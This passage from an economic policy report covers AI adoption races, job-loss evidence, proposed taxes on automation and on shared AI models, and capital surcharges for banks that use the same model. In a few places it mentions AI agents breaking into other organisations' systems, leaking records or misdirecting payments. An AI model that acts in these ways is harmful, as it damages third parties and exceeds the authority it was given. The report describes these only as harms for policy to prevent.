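APMdigest reports a survey in which 64% of chief executives said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. BCG found that Western chief executives were less confident than those in India and Greater China that AI would pay off, and more likely to invest out of pressure or fear of falling behind.

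These answers fit a Red Queen equilibrium, but fear of falling behind can also lead firms to make useful investments, such as the one that made claims handling cheaper in the earlier insurance example.

*Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, is the study mentioned earlier, in which firms in 12 EU countries responded to news about domestic competitors but not significantly to news about foreign ones. In late 2025 the researchers asked 3,316 firms how many similar firms had invested in AI, and most guessed too low. They then gave the true figures to half of the firms, chosen at random. Those firms planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. Because the choice was random, we can be fairly confident that the information caused the difference.

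For each percentage-point increase in the share of domestic competitors it expected to invest in AI, a firm raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 percentage points. The researchers don't yet know whether the firms carried out these plans.

The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of fearing the loss of customers from the effect of learning that AI works. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response where the domestic market was less concentrated, which suggests that competition played a role. But in the Italian experiment by Cullen and colleagues, the effect on plans for robots was somewhat larger in more concentrated markets, though the difference was not statistically significant.

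Both teams suggest that firms may invest too little because they underestimate how many of their competitors have adopted. This follows if firms that learn of their rivals' adoption mainly conclude that AI is useful. If they mainly become afraid of losing customers, telling every firm what its rivals are doing could make overinvestment worse.

### Have job losses from AI reduced demand?

The layoff trap operates only if AI reduces what workers earn and those workers then spend less at the firms that automate. The available data are mostly about jobs.

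Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

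AI is only one possible cause of the fall. The report also cites higher interest rates, which make expansion more expensive, and heavy hiring during the pandemic. A comparison with the old trend can't separate these causes. The fall is also measured from five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have replaced many workers with it.

One finding in the report points more specifically to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it had barely changed in the economy as a whole. But some of these industries may also have hired the most during the pandemic.

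*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) went further towards isolating the effect of AI. It used monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

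Their estimate controls for shocks to each firm. If higher interest rates lead a company to hire fewer people in every occupation, for example, that doesn't affect the comparison between its exposed and less exposed occupations. The estimate could still be misleading if firms had hired too many people specifically in exposed occupations, such as junior programmers. The result held when the researchers excluded technology firms, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

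Other data show less change. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarises a New York Fed study that found little evidence in job postings of lower demand for AI-exposed work, although hiring has slowed generally since 2022. In the Census Bureau survey, Bonney and colleagues found that only 2% of firms using AI had reduced employment as a result. But they also found that employment tended to be falling at firms that had built AI more deeply into their operations, so the effect could grow as adoption deepens.

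Even if AI caused the whole white-collar shortfall, the loss of demand could be much smaller than the missing salaries. The rest of the US economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell by 700,000, so total employment rose by 3.7 million. Someone who would have become an analyst may have taken a job elsewhere, perhaps at lower pay. In the seven-firm example, the gap between the firms' choice and the cooperative optimum would shrink from 30 percentage points to 13 if displaced workers recovered 70% of their pay instead of 30%.

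Total consumer spending wouldn't settle the question, because it also depends on interest rates, share prices and many other things. Unlike the job counts above, a better test would follow people who lost work, or never got it, because of AI, and record what they earned and where they spent it.

Forecasts suggest that many displaced workers would struggle to change jobs. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. If the others have to retrain without pay, some may reach their borrowing limits, as in Beraja and Zorzi's model. These estimates are projections and don't show what has happened to workers displaced so far.

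### Which links in the models have researchers observed?

Each model depends on a chain of events, and the evidence so far covers only part of each chain.

| Model | Observed so far | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Race to stay ahead of rivals | High-frequency traders race for speed at investors' expense, and firms plan more AI when they learn that domestic rivals have invested | AI adoption takes more from rivals than adopters and customers gain |
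| Crowded trading signals | Returns to some AI strategies have fallen | Wider use of AI caused the fall |
| Shared models | Language models make similar errors in stock advice, and large investors' portfolios have become slightly more alike | Many firms suffer a common AI failure, and damage grows faster than the number of failures |
| Harm to outsiders | AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems | Firms adopt more AI because others bear part of the harm |
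| Layoff trap | Some firms replace labour with much cheaper AI, and young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground | The affected workers spend less, and this lowers firms' joint profit |
| Workers who can't borrow | Earlier layoffs caused large, lasting losses of earnings | Workers displaced by AI cut their spending because they can't borrow |
| Knowledge that rivals can copy | Research raises other firms' productivity, and AI workers seem to carry knowledge between employers | Rivals benefit when a firm buys a finished AI tool |

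## What would a tax on the external cost of AI adoption have to do?

A Pigouvian tax has to match the wedge, so a government needs to estimate the wedge to set the right rate. We start with the layoff model because it gives a formula for the wedge.

### From the wedge to the rate

When one of the seven firms in the earlier example automates a job, the sector loses $35,000 of spending a year, the amount called ℓ. The firm bears one seventh of that, $5,000, and its rivals bear the other $30,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the tax per automated job equal to the rivals' loss:

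ℓ(1 − 1/N) = $35,000 × 6/7 = $30,000

The tax is $30,000 per automated job, or 0.30 of the $100,000 wage. It reduces a firm's gain from automating one more job, before installation costs, from $65,000 to $35,000, so each firm stops automating at the cooperative optimum of 35% instead of at 65%.

Each firm then pays $10.5 million a year on its 350 automated jobs, which leaves it $6 million worse off than with no tax. If the government returns the revenue in equal shares, each firm is $4.5 million better off than with no tax. The rebate must not depend on how much the firm itself automates, or it would cancel the incentive to automate less.

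The tax can help even if its rate isn't exact. At $15,000, half the right rate, firms automate 50% of jobs, and their joint loss from over-automation falls from $31.5 million to $7.9 million. But a tax of $60,000, twice the right rate, cuts automation to 5%, which costs the firms as much as having no tax.

The tax rate has to be higher when the AI is better. In the earlier case where AI produces 10% more than a person, the tax has to include about $15,000 more to correct for firms' attempts to take sales from one another, for a total of $45,000 per job.

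The tax could also shrink over time. If the government spends the revenue on retraining and displaced workers then recover 70% of their pay instead of 30%, the right rate drops to about $12,900. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2022 paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire.

### How the tax compares with other policies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare the automation tax with five alternatives. The next table applies their formulas to the seven firms.

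| Policy | Share of jobs firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| 20% tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Retraining raises recovered pay to 70% | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| Six of the seven firms cooperate | 44% on average | 35% | 9 |
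| $30,000 tax per automated job | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income goes to everyone, whether or not they have lost a job. It raises spending in the sector by the same amount however much a firm automates, so it doesn't change what the firm gains from automating one more job. It could make the problem slightly worse, because higher profits attract new firms. With fourteen firms instead of seven, each would automate 67.5% of its jobs.

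A profit tax fails for a similar reason. The last job that a firm automates brings in $65,000 and costs $65,000 to automate, so it adds no profit to tax. Every earlier job adds some profit, and the firm keeps four fifths of it after a 20% tax, so it still automates those jobs. This is true only if the firm can deduct the whole installation cost from its taxable profit. The deduction rules can therefore matter more than the tax rate. If the firm couldn't deduct any of the cost, it would keep only $52,000 of the $65,000 and would stop automating at 52%.

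Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and the cooperative optimum, because each displaced worker cuts spending by less. Firms automate slightly more, but the cooperative optimum rises by much more. Severance pay also narrows the gap, but can't close it unless it replaces all the lost spending. The owners of rival firms bear most of that loss and take no part in negotiating severance.

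Profit-sharing returns some money to people who spend it in the sector, but firms would still automate 61% of jobs even if workers received all the profits. A firm also would not share profits voluntarily to support demand, because each dollar it gives away raises its own sales by about seven cents. Workers spend half of the dollar in the sector, and the firm receives one seventh of that.

Agreements among the firms break down because a firm can earn more by leaving. Suppose all seven sign a binding agreement to maximise their joint profit, and each earns $6.1 million more than without AI. If one withdraws and the others continue to cooperate, the remaining six automate 40% of their jobs and the one that left automates 65%. Its gain rises to $9.1 million, while the gain for each of the others falls to $4.8 million. The next firm to leave would raise its gain from $4.8 million to $6.6 million.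 Firms keep leaving until three remain, and those three automate 55% of their jobs.

### What the ranking depends on

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas state their ranking for a market with many firms, where displaced workers recover only part of their pay, workers spend only part of their income in the sector, and firms can't observe one another's automation. The ranking depends heavily on the last condition, because a few firms that could verify each other's automation might enforce an agreement as effective as the tax. The case for the tax rests on the assumption that a government can observe automation that rival firms can't, because it can demand payroll and purchasing records.

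The ranking also assumes that installing AI stays expensive. Once it is cheap enough that automating every job maximises the firms' joint profit, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the ranking should reverse. Firms' automation decisions would no longer need correcting, so they would tax profits and pay out the money as a basic income.

A more serious limitation is that the $30,000 rate maximises the firms' joint profit and leaves out their customers. For society, the right rate depends on how much displaced workers value their free time. If they place no value on it, no automation is worthwhile, as the earlier example showed, and preventing it would take a tax of $65,000 per job. If they value it as much as the pay they lose, automating up to 70% of jobs is worthwhile. Firms stop at 65% because each counts as a loss $5,000 of revenue that its customers gain through lower prices, so the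 right policy is a $5,000 subsidy. A government could not choose between this tax and this subsidy from ℓ alone, even if it measured ℓ perfectly.

### Charging for shared mistakes and lost skill

Other models imply taxes on different activities. In Meng and Chen's model of AI trading, a fund weakens a signal only through the part of its trading that it has in common with other AI funds, because unrelated errors cancel out. A tax based on this model would fall on correlated orders, regardless of how much the fund spends on AI. Two funds that use the same software to place orders but make different forecasts would owe nothing.

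The tax would have to distinguish shared mistakes from shared knowledge, which is difficult. One of Meng and Chen's proposed measures is how often two AI funds change their holdings of a share in the same direction, minus the one half expected by chance. Two funds that do so for 70% of shares score 0.2, whether they made the same mistake or correctly spotted the same underpriced shares. In the second case, their buying would make prices more accurate. The measure also relies on quarterly filings, which miss crashes that last minutes. The tax on fast trading that Biais and colleagues studied has a simpler base, since a regulator can see who pays for a fast connection.

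Most of what funds take from each other goes to the investors on the other side of their trades, so the tax should cover only the added risk of a crash. Meng and Chen include that risk in their overinvestment formula but don't give a value for it that could be used to calculate a tax rate.

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) proposes a tax on delegating thinking to AI. Each person in the model has a stock of skill, which is the ability to reason and check work unaided, and a stock of cognitive debt, which is work produced with AI that the person couldn't reproduce or correct alone. Delegating more raises output now, but the person practises less, so skill falls and debt grows. The debt reduces output only when the AI fails or meets a task beyond its ability, and the loss is proportional to the debt.

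The chance of a widespread failure rises with the ratio of total debt to total skill. It also rises when fewer companies supply the AI, because their users are more likely to fail together. The tax per unit of delegated work is the sum of three charges.

The systemic-risk charge is the increase in the chance of a crisis multiplied by the loss the crisis would cause. Suppose that delegating another 1% of a profession's work raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion failure from 2% to 2.1%. The charge for that 1% would be $10 million a year.

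The tax would also have to charge for lost skill. A programmer who can find errors in AI-written code protects everyone who uses the code and can train newcomers. The programmer counts the personal benefit of staying skilled but ignores the benefit to others. If an hour of unaided practice is worth $50 to the programmer and $65 to everyone, including the programmer, the tax should be $15 for each hour of practice lost to AI.

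Meng's tax also covers competition among workers to use more AI. Employers compare each worker's output with the average and penalise anyone who falls short. When some workers use more AI, the average rises, so others feel pressure to use more as well.

The model gives little support for including a charge for the race in the tax. Everyone is identical and produces the average, so nobody incurs the penalty for falling below it, and the planner's measure of welfare leaves the penalty out. A race is still possible, because a person who cut back alone would fall below the average. But Meng's equation for individual choice is the same as it would be without the penalty. Adding a charge for the race to that equation would push AI use below the level Meng identifies as best.

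Governments would have to raise the tax during calm periods, just when AI seemed safest. People in the model lower their estimate of the risk after every year without a crisis, so they delegate more and the true risk grows. If the estimate falls by 10% a year, it drops from 30% to about 10% after ten calm years. The three charges cover only harm to others, so people who underestimated the risk to themselves would still delegate too much.

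Meng describes the size of the skill loss as an open question. The paper cites an experiment in which consultants who relied heavily on AI did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's ability. The experiment is evidence of misplaced trust during a task, but it doesn't show that people lose skill over several years.

### Before or after the harm?

A government can tax the harm it expects or wait and charge for the harm that occurs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares these two policies when an AI developer is more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society.

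Suppose a new system would be worth $100 million to its users, and the developer could charge them all of it. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the system will do $2 billion of damage to others, so the expected harm is $200 million and the developer shouldn't release it. The developer thinks the chance is only 2%. If the tax equals the actual damage, the developer expects to pay $40 million and releases the system. If the regulator charges $200 million in advance, the developer doesn't release it.

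*Limited liability*, which caps what a company can be made to pay, weakens the later tax further. If the developer can lose at most its $100 million of revenue, it expects to pay only $10 million, even if it agrees with the regulator about the risk.

A tax in advance works less well for testing. In the model, the developer can first test the system on a limited number of users to learn whether it is safe. More users make a clear result more likely but expose more people to harm. An optimistic developer expects the test to clear the system for sale, so it values the test too highly and includes too many people. The regulator could correct for this if it knew how optimistic the developer was. But it would have to tax more optimistic developers more, so developers would all claim to be worried about safety.

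Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct regulation works better. The regulator sets the size of the test, then uses the result to approve the system or withdraw it. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome according to society's view of the risk, even with limited liability. But if developers are optimistic because they know more, the regulator will block some useful systems.

A regulator could test and approve a handful of new AI models each year, but it couldn't review every insurer's decision to automate a claims desk. A tax is more practical when many firms each do a little harm.

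### When the seller's price already discourages adoption

A tax can do damage if the seller's markup already discourages adoption, as in the ten-adopter example. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, ask how a monopoly seller of AI should set its price if it cares about society as well as profit. The rule they derive is

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

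where P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. A seller that wants only profit sets M at 1. Concern for efficiency pulls M towards 0, where the price equals the cost. M rises if the seller wants to protect workers' wages, or if its AI competes mainly with low-paid workers.

Suppose a unit costs $20 to supply and ε is 2. A seller that wants only profit charges $40. The price would be about $27 if M were 0.5 and $50 if M were 1.2.

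Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 US occupations, assuming an AI could do each job at half the cost of a worker. A seller that valued both profit and welfare should charge less than the profit-maximising price in every case, because the efficiency gain far outweighed the effect on inequality. Only a seller focused on avoiding disruption to workers should charge more than that price, and only in the short run. A seller that cared equally about welfare and disruption should start near the profit-maximising price and lower it towards cost later.

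They conclude that taxing AI to protect workers could backfire, because a seller with market power already restricts the use of AI. In the example, a tax of $5 a unit would raise the profit-maximising price by $10, from $40 to $50. Similarly, in the layoff model, the right tax would be zero if the whole $30,000 a year that the seven firms pay for AI were the seller's profit, because the markup would already match the harm to rivals.

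Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that their argument is weaker when several companies compete to sell AI. Their model also leaves out the harms that motivate most of the taxes above, including common failures and damage to outsiders. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council of Anthropic, which sells AI.

### What could a government tax?

Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax can discourage harm, share AI's gains and costs more evenly, or pay for regulators. What to tax depends on which of these goals the government has.

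A tax on automated jobs would come closest to taxing the harm in the layoff model, but these jobs are hard to count. Payroll records show when a firm dismisses 50 clerks, but not when it buys AI instead of hiring 50. The Burning Glass Institute attributed the US shortfall in white-collar jobs to employers not hiring. A tax on dismissals would also favour new firms that never employed anyone to do the work.

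Computing is easier to measure, since utilities already record the electricity and water that data centres use. Faivre and Cen show that a tax on electricity encourages AI companies to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to make their demand more predictable. If a utility builds for demand that never arrives, it may recover the cost from its other customers. Ohio's regulator has addressed this with pricing rules that require large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years.

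Electricity use is a reasonable tax base for the harm to neighbours' electricity bills but a poor one for most other harms. An AI agent that replaces a clerk may use no more power than one that checks contracts nobody used to read. It can also be hard to tell which electricity is used for AI. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine whose results later help to train a model.

A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, has the same weakness. If the tax is a percentage of AI spending, it has another, because the charge falls when AI gets cheaper. If AI costs $30,000 per automated job, a 100% tax gives the right charge for the seven firms. If the price falls to $3,000, the same tax raises only $3,000 per job, although each automated job still costs rivals $30,000. The rate would have to rise to 1,000% to keep the charge at $30,000.

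Meng's tax would also need to distinguish uses of AI that replace thinking from uses that strengthen it. The number of tokens used may not reveal the difference, since a student who asks a chatbot to write an essay may use as many as one who asks it to criticise a draft.

Some harms are poor candidates for any tax. Faivre and Cen mention privacy loss and discrimination, where people have rights that a company shouldn't be able to violate for a fee.

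Even with a good tax base, the right rate depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The tax for the seven firms should be $18,000 per job if workers spend 30% of their income in the sector, and $42,000 if they spend 70%. If displaced workers move to jobs that pay 20% more, it should instead be a subsidy of about $8,600. Rates may also have to differ between sectors, because in Pinter's model a charge on the wrong sector lowers welfare.

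### Relocation and lobbying

Firms can avoid a national tax by moving the taxed activity abroad, and how easily they can do so depends on what is taxed. A company can run the same AI from a data centre in another country, so a tax on computing may drive servers abroad without saving any jobs. A tax on automated jobs applies wherever the servers are, but a firm can avoid it by moving the whole office abroad, and firms that stay may lose business to foreign rivals that don't pay it.

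Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a border adjustment, which would charge imports as if the tax applied where they were produced. Some governments already apply or plan such charges for the carbon emitted in making imported goods. A border adjustment for AI would be harder to apply to services, because customs officers can't see how much of a foreign insurer's claims work AI does.

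Lobbying could distort the tax in either direction. If the government keeps the revenue, each of the seven firms loses $6 million a year and has reason to fight the tax, even though it corrects a problem that hurts them all. If the government returns the revenue to the firms, each gains $4.5 million a year and should welcome the tax. Their customers would then pay $73.5 million a year more, because less automation keeps demand and prices higher. A tax with a rebate to firms can therefore work much like a cartel, with the government enforcing an agreement to automate less that the firms couldn't keep on their own.

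### Proposals in the United States

Politicians and AI companies have begun to propose specific taxes and funds. Faivre and Cen list the following.

| Proposal | Who would pay, and on what | Stage reached by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Senator Bernie Sanders) | Large AI companies, through a one-time tax based on their stock | Bill introduced in Congress |
| AI Horizon Fund (Senator Mark Kelly) | Technology firms, through contributions for workers, infrastructure and the environment | Part of a policy roadmap |
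| AI tax (Senator Elizabeth Warren) | AI companies, with attention to data centres' energy use | Public call for a tax |
| Virginia's data-centre tax | Data centres, on the electricity they use | Approved by state lawmakers |

Virginia's tax appears to be the first in the US tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their tax incentives for data centres or attach conditions to them. OpenAI has revived a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, for an American Equity Fund that would give the public a share of the gains from owning AI companies.

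Most of these plans are meant to raise or share money, and they would do little to change how much AI other firms adopt. Sanders's tax would take a share of the value that AI companies have already built. It would not change the return on their next investment unless they expected the government to repeat it, and it wouldn't charge an insurer for replacing its clerks with AI. Virginia's tax rises with electricity use, so it gives data centres a reason to use less, but it charges the same whether the AI displaces workers or helps them.

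A tax can be easier to pass in the US Senate than other kinds of AI regulation. Through a procedure called budget reconciliation, the Senate can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen see this as a reason to consider taxes when Congress is deadlocked. Lawmakers might also choose a tax for this reason when testing or an approval rule would work better.

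## Can capital requirements correct the risk that firms share?

A tax on AI adoption takes money from a firm before any harm occurs. Bank regulators more often rely on a *capital requirement*, a rule that at least a certain share of a bank's funding must come from its owners. Like a tax, the rule makes risk more expensive, but the money stays in the bank, where it can absorb losses. Some economists now want to extend capital requirements to financial firms that depend on the same AI models.

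### The two jobs of capital

Suppose a bank pays for $100 million of loans with $8 million from its owners and $92 million from depositors. If the loans lose $5 million, the owners bear the whole loss. If they lose $12 million, the owners lose their $8 million, and the depositors, or the government that insures them, lose the other $4 million.

Capital also affects which risks the owners choose to take. The bank could, for example, put the $100 million into a venture with a 90% chance of gaining $4 million and a 10% chance of losing $50 million. On average the venture loses $1.4 million. But the owners can lose only their $8 million, so they expect to gain $2.8 million. They would turn the venture down only if they had to put up more than $36 million of their own money.

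Capital costs a bank more than borrowing does. If owners expect a return of 10% a year and lenders accept 4%, replacing $1 million of debt with owners' money adds $60,000 a year to the bank's costs. The real increase is probably smaller, because owners accept a lower return from a safer bank.

However, capital requirements discourage a bank only from risking losses that it would bear itself. If a bank's AI agent damages another company's systems and the bank never has to pay, its owners lose nothing, no matter how much capital they have put in.

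### Why a bank's own risk isn't enough

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international standards for bank capital. They start from the expected loss on each loan, which is the chance of default, times the share of the loan the bank would lose, times the amount lent. A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 45% loss has an expected loss of $9,000. Banks cover expected losses with the interest they charge and hold capital for worse years. As Nagaraj and Lee explain, the capital formula is meant to cover losses in all but the worst 0.1% of cases. It also accounts for the chance that many of a bank's borrowers will default together when the economy is weak.

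The formula requires the same capital from two banks with equally risky loans, even if one would fail alone and the other would fail along with its rivals. Pedersen (2018) compares Barings with Lehman Brothers. Barings collapsed in 1995 after one trader's hidden losses, and because other banks were healthy, one of them could buy it. Lehman collapsed in 2008, when much of the banking system was also short of capital.

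*Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) turned this difference into a measure. In its model, the wider economy suffers when banks as a group have too little capital. Each bank's contribution is its *systemic expected shortfall*, the amount of capital it is expected to lack in such a crisis.

For example, suppose two banks each have $10 billion of capital, need $8 billion to operate normally, and could lose $6 billion in a bad year. Bank A's losses are largely unrelated to other banks' losses, so it expects to lose only $1 billion in a crisis and would still have enough capital. Bank B holds the same assets as its rivals, so it would lose the full $6 billion in a crisis, leaving it $4 billion short of what it needs. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 5% and each missing dollar costs the rest of the economy 50 cents, Bank B should pay $100 million a year and Bank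 A nothing. Bank B could avoid the charge by raising another $4 billion of capital or by holding different assets from its rivals.

Pedersen lists three ways to give banks this incentive: a higher capital requirement, a fee, or compulsory insurance against losses in a crisis.

### The surcharges that banks already face

Regulators already require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, names these banks each year. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), banks are scored on thirteen indicators of things such as size, complexity and links to other institutions.

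The surcharge ranges from 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The November 2025 list had 29 banks, none in the top band. S&P Global (2025) reported that Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up from 1.5% to 2%, while Deutsche Bank moved down from 1.5% to 1%.

National regulators can also set a *countercyclical buffer*, normally between 0% and 2.5%. They raise it when lending grows quickly and lower it in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses without cutting back on loans. A bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets, a surcharge of 1.5% and a buffer of 1% needs $10 billion in capital on top of its other requirements. In a downturn, the regulator could release the buffer's $4 billion.

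Neither rule depends on how similar banks are. Twenty medium-sized banks could all use the same AI model to approve loans without facing a capital surcharge for it.

### Charging for dependence on a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee propose a charge that rises as more institutions depend on the same model, similar to the surcharge on global banks. EU and UK rules require an assessment of this concentration, but Nagaraj and Lee consider that insufficient and also want limits on it.

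They argue that a model with more users is a more attractive target for attackers. In one of their examples, the chance of an attack is the number of users divided by 2,000. If an attack costs each user $1 million, the 101st user adds $50,000 to the expected losses of the first 100, and the 1,001st adds $500,000 to those of the first 1,000. A new user ignores this harm, so the charge should rise with the number of users.

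Meng and Chen propose capital surcharges for highly correlated AI models, as part of a stress test for many models making the same mistake. They would measure this risk with an index that they say maps directly to their crash multiplier. But the index omits one of the multiplier's four inputs, how far trades move prices, so the same index value can correspond to a multiplier of 1.18 or 1.54, the two ends of their range.

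They describe this amplification of 18% to 54% as significant relative to the countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5%. But the amplification is a percentage of a loss, while the buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets. If a crash would otherwise cost a bank 3% of those assets, the amplification would add between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points, and a full buffer would cover that increase.

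A surcharge could require a bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets to hold extra capital equal to 0.5% of those assets, or $1 billion, if it uses the same credit model as most of its rivals. At the earlier cost of $60,000 per million, the extra capital would cost the bank $60 million a year. The bank would switch to a different model if that model cost $40 million a year more to run. If it cost $80 million more, the bank would keep the shared model but have more capital to absorb losses if the model failed.

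Neither paper estimates the right rate. Meng and Chen simulated other rules but not the surcharge, and they leave its design to future research.

### Harm that capital can't absorb

Nagaraj and Lee also argue, for three reasons, that capital has no real equivalent for the harm that AI agents do. The first is that bank losses are all measured in money, whereas an agent might leak customers' records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in one session, and these harms have no common unit.

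They also point out that a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, while safeguards against agents aren't interchangeable. For example, hiring more people to review an agent's decisions doesn't make its payments easier to reverse. Capital reserves also can't undo permanent harm, such as the leak of secret records.

This argument is compatible with their proposed surcharge, because a charge can discourage firms from adopting a model that many others already use even if the money could never repair the damage. Capital can still cover financial damage, such as refunds and trading losses. Where the harm can't be repaired, a fee paid to the government would discourage firms just as well as a capital requirement.

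For permanent harm, Nagaraj and Lee recommend prevention, such as denying an agent the authority to make large payments on its own. Firms invest too little in it because a break-in at one firm can spread to others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, prevention saved other firms about two and a half times as much as it saved the firm that paid for it. Requiring every firm to meet the level of prevention that was best for the whole group cut expected harm by 39%.

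The required level was highest for the firms from which an attack could spread furthest. In this model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so getting firms to agree on higher standards wouldn't be enough without a binding rule. The inputs are again illustrative.

### Measuring how similar firms are

Toledo and colleagues argue that size is the wrong thing for regulators to measure, although regulators are used to watching large institutions. Ten large funds whose errors cancel out can be safer than 100 small funds that share most of their errors. A limit on large funds would restrict the safer group and miss the more dangerous one. It could also increase the risk that firms share if it pushed them onto a common platform.

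Toledo and colleagues would instead measure how closely funds' positions or forecast errors move together. Supervisors already review models one firm at a time, and could use these reviews to compare firms, for instance by running several lenders' models on the same past loan applications to see whether they made the same mistakes. This would separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge, which a comparison of forecasts or trades would not do.

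Danielsson and Uthemann propose a registry in which financial institutions would record every AI system they use for critical functions. The registry would show which institutions rely on the same supplier, but models from different suppliers can still share training data.

A limit on correlation would be easy to evade. Meng and Chen tentatively suggest a maximum of 0.5 for systemically important institutions, compared with their estimate of 0.60 today. Suppose each firm's forecast errors have a variance of 100, of which 60 is shared with other firms, so the correlation is 0.6. If each firm adds independent random noise with a variance of 20 to its forecasts, the correlation falls to 60/120, or 0.5. Every firm then meets the limit, but its forecasts are less accurate and the shared error is as large as before.

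The timing of the measurement also matters. In the model of Toledo and colleagues, a degree of similarity that is harmless in a healthy economy can worsen a crisis when the economy weakens. Funds also tend to copy successful strategies in calm periods. Toledo and colleagues therefore want regulators to encourage variety in good times, much as they build up the countercyclical buffer.

Using a variety of models can reduce accuracy, because the best model may be the one everyone wants to use. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much accuracy in normal times is worth giving up for safety in a crisis.

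### When a standard makes firms more alike

A regulator worried about bad models might publish a good one and require firms to compare their own with it. Toledo and colleagues call this self-defeating because it pushes firms towards the same errors. In their model, shared errors cause swings in lending that grow with the square root of the fraction of error variance that funds have in common. If an official model raised that fraction from 30% to 60%, the swings would be 41% larger.

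A capital rule could accidentally encourage the similarity that a surcharge is meant to discourage. If banks needed less capital when they used an approved model, they would have a reason to adopt it. Danielsson and Uthemann note that regulation already leads firms to collect similar data, and that a few large vendors sell standardised data to many of them.

Stress tests carry a similar risk if firms design their models to pass a scenario they know in advance. Toledo and colleagues warn against imposing a common scenario, but Meng and Chen's proposed test depends on a common shock. A regulator could reduce the conflict by applying an unannounced shock to each firm's own model and changing the shock every year.

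### Liability and insurance outside banking

No regulator sets capital requirements for retailers or software companies. Making such a firm liable for the damage it causes would bring its private return closer to the social return, up to what the firm can pay. Liability works best when the victim can trace the harm to one firm. If 100 lenders' models fail together and small businesses can't borrow anywhere, no single lender has caused the shortage.

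The company that supplied the model is a better target. If each of its 100 users lost $10 million, a supplier liable for those losses would face claims of $1 billion. This liability would give it a reason to consider the risk of a common failure, which each user ignores. But a supplier that couldn't pay $1 billion would still take too much risk.

Cecchetti and colleagues, who advised the European Systemic Risk Board, therefore suggest "skin-in-the-game" requirements for AI providers. They compare these to rules that make mortgage borrowers put up some of their own wealth. Such requirements would work only if the law made clear who is responsible when AI contributes to harm.

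Compulsory insurance would help ensure victims are paid, and the premium could also discourage firms from sharing a model. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. Expected claims are $100,000 per firm each year, whether or not the firms share a model. If their models are unrelated, a fund of $40 million would cover all claims in about 299 years out of 300. If they share one model, the insurer would need $1 billion for the year in which every firm claims.

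If holding that capital costs an extra 6% a year, the insurer has to charge each firm about $124,000 when the firms use unrelated models, but $700,000 when they share one. A careful insurer's prices would therefore work much like a surcharge on the shared model.

Insurers may not be so careful. Nagaraj and Lee argue that past claims are a poor guide to the worst attacks. Most recorded incidents are the work of criminals seeking profit, who tend to avoid the central systems that an attacker seeking disruption would target. Premiums based on past claims would then be too low. Cecchetti and colleagues add that a few insurers might take on most of the AI risk, which would create a new systemic risk outside the traditional financial system.

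### Supervising the suppliers

Regulators can also supervise the technology companies on which many financial firms depend, as the EU does through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). According to Cecchetti and colleagues, DORA covers only the cloud computing services of critical suppliers and aims to keep those services running. It doesn't address the systemic risks that the suppliers create.

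The UK named its first "critical third parties" in July 2026. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* lists them as units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. Banks and insurers remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

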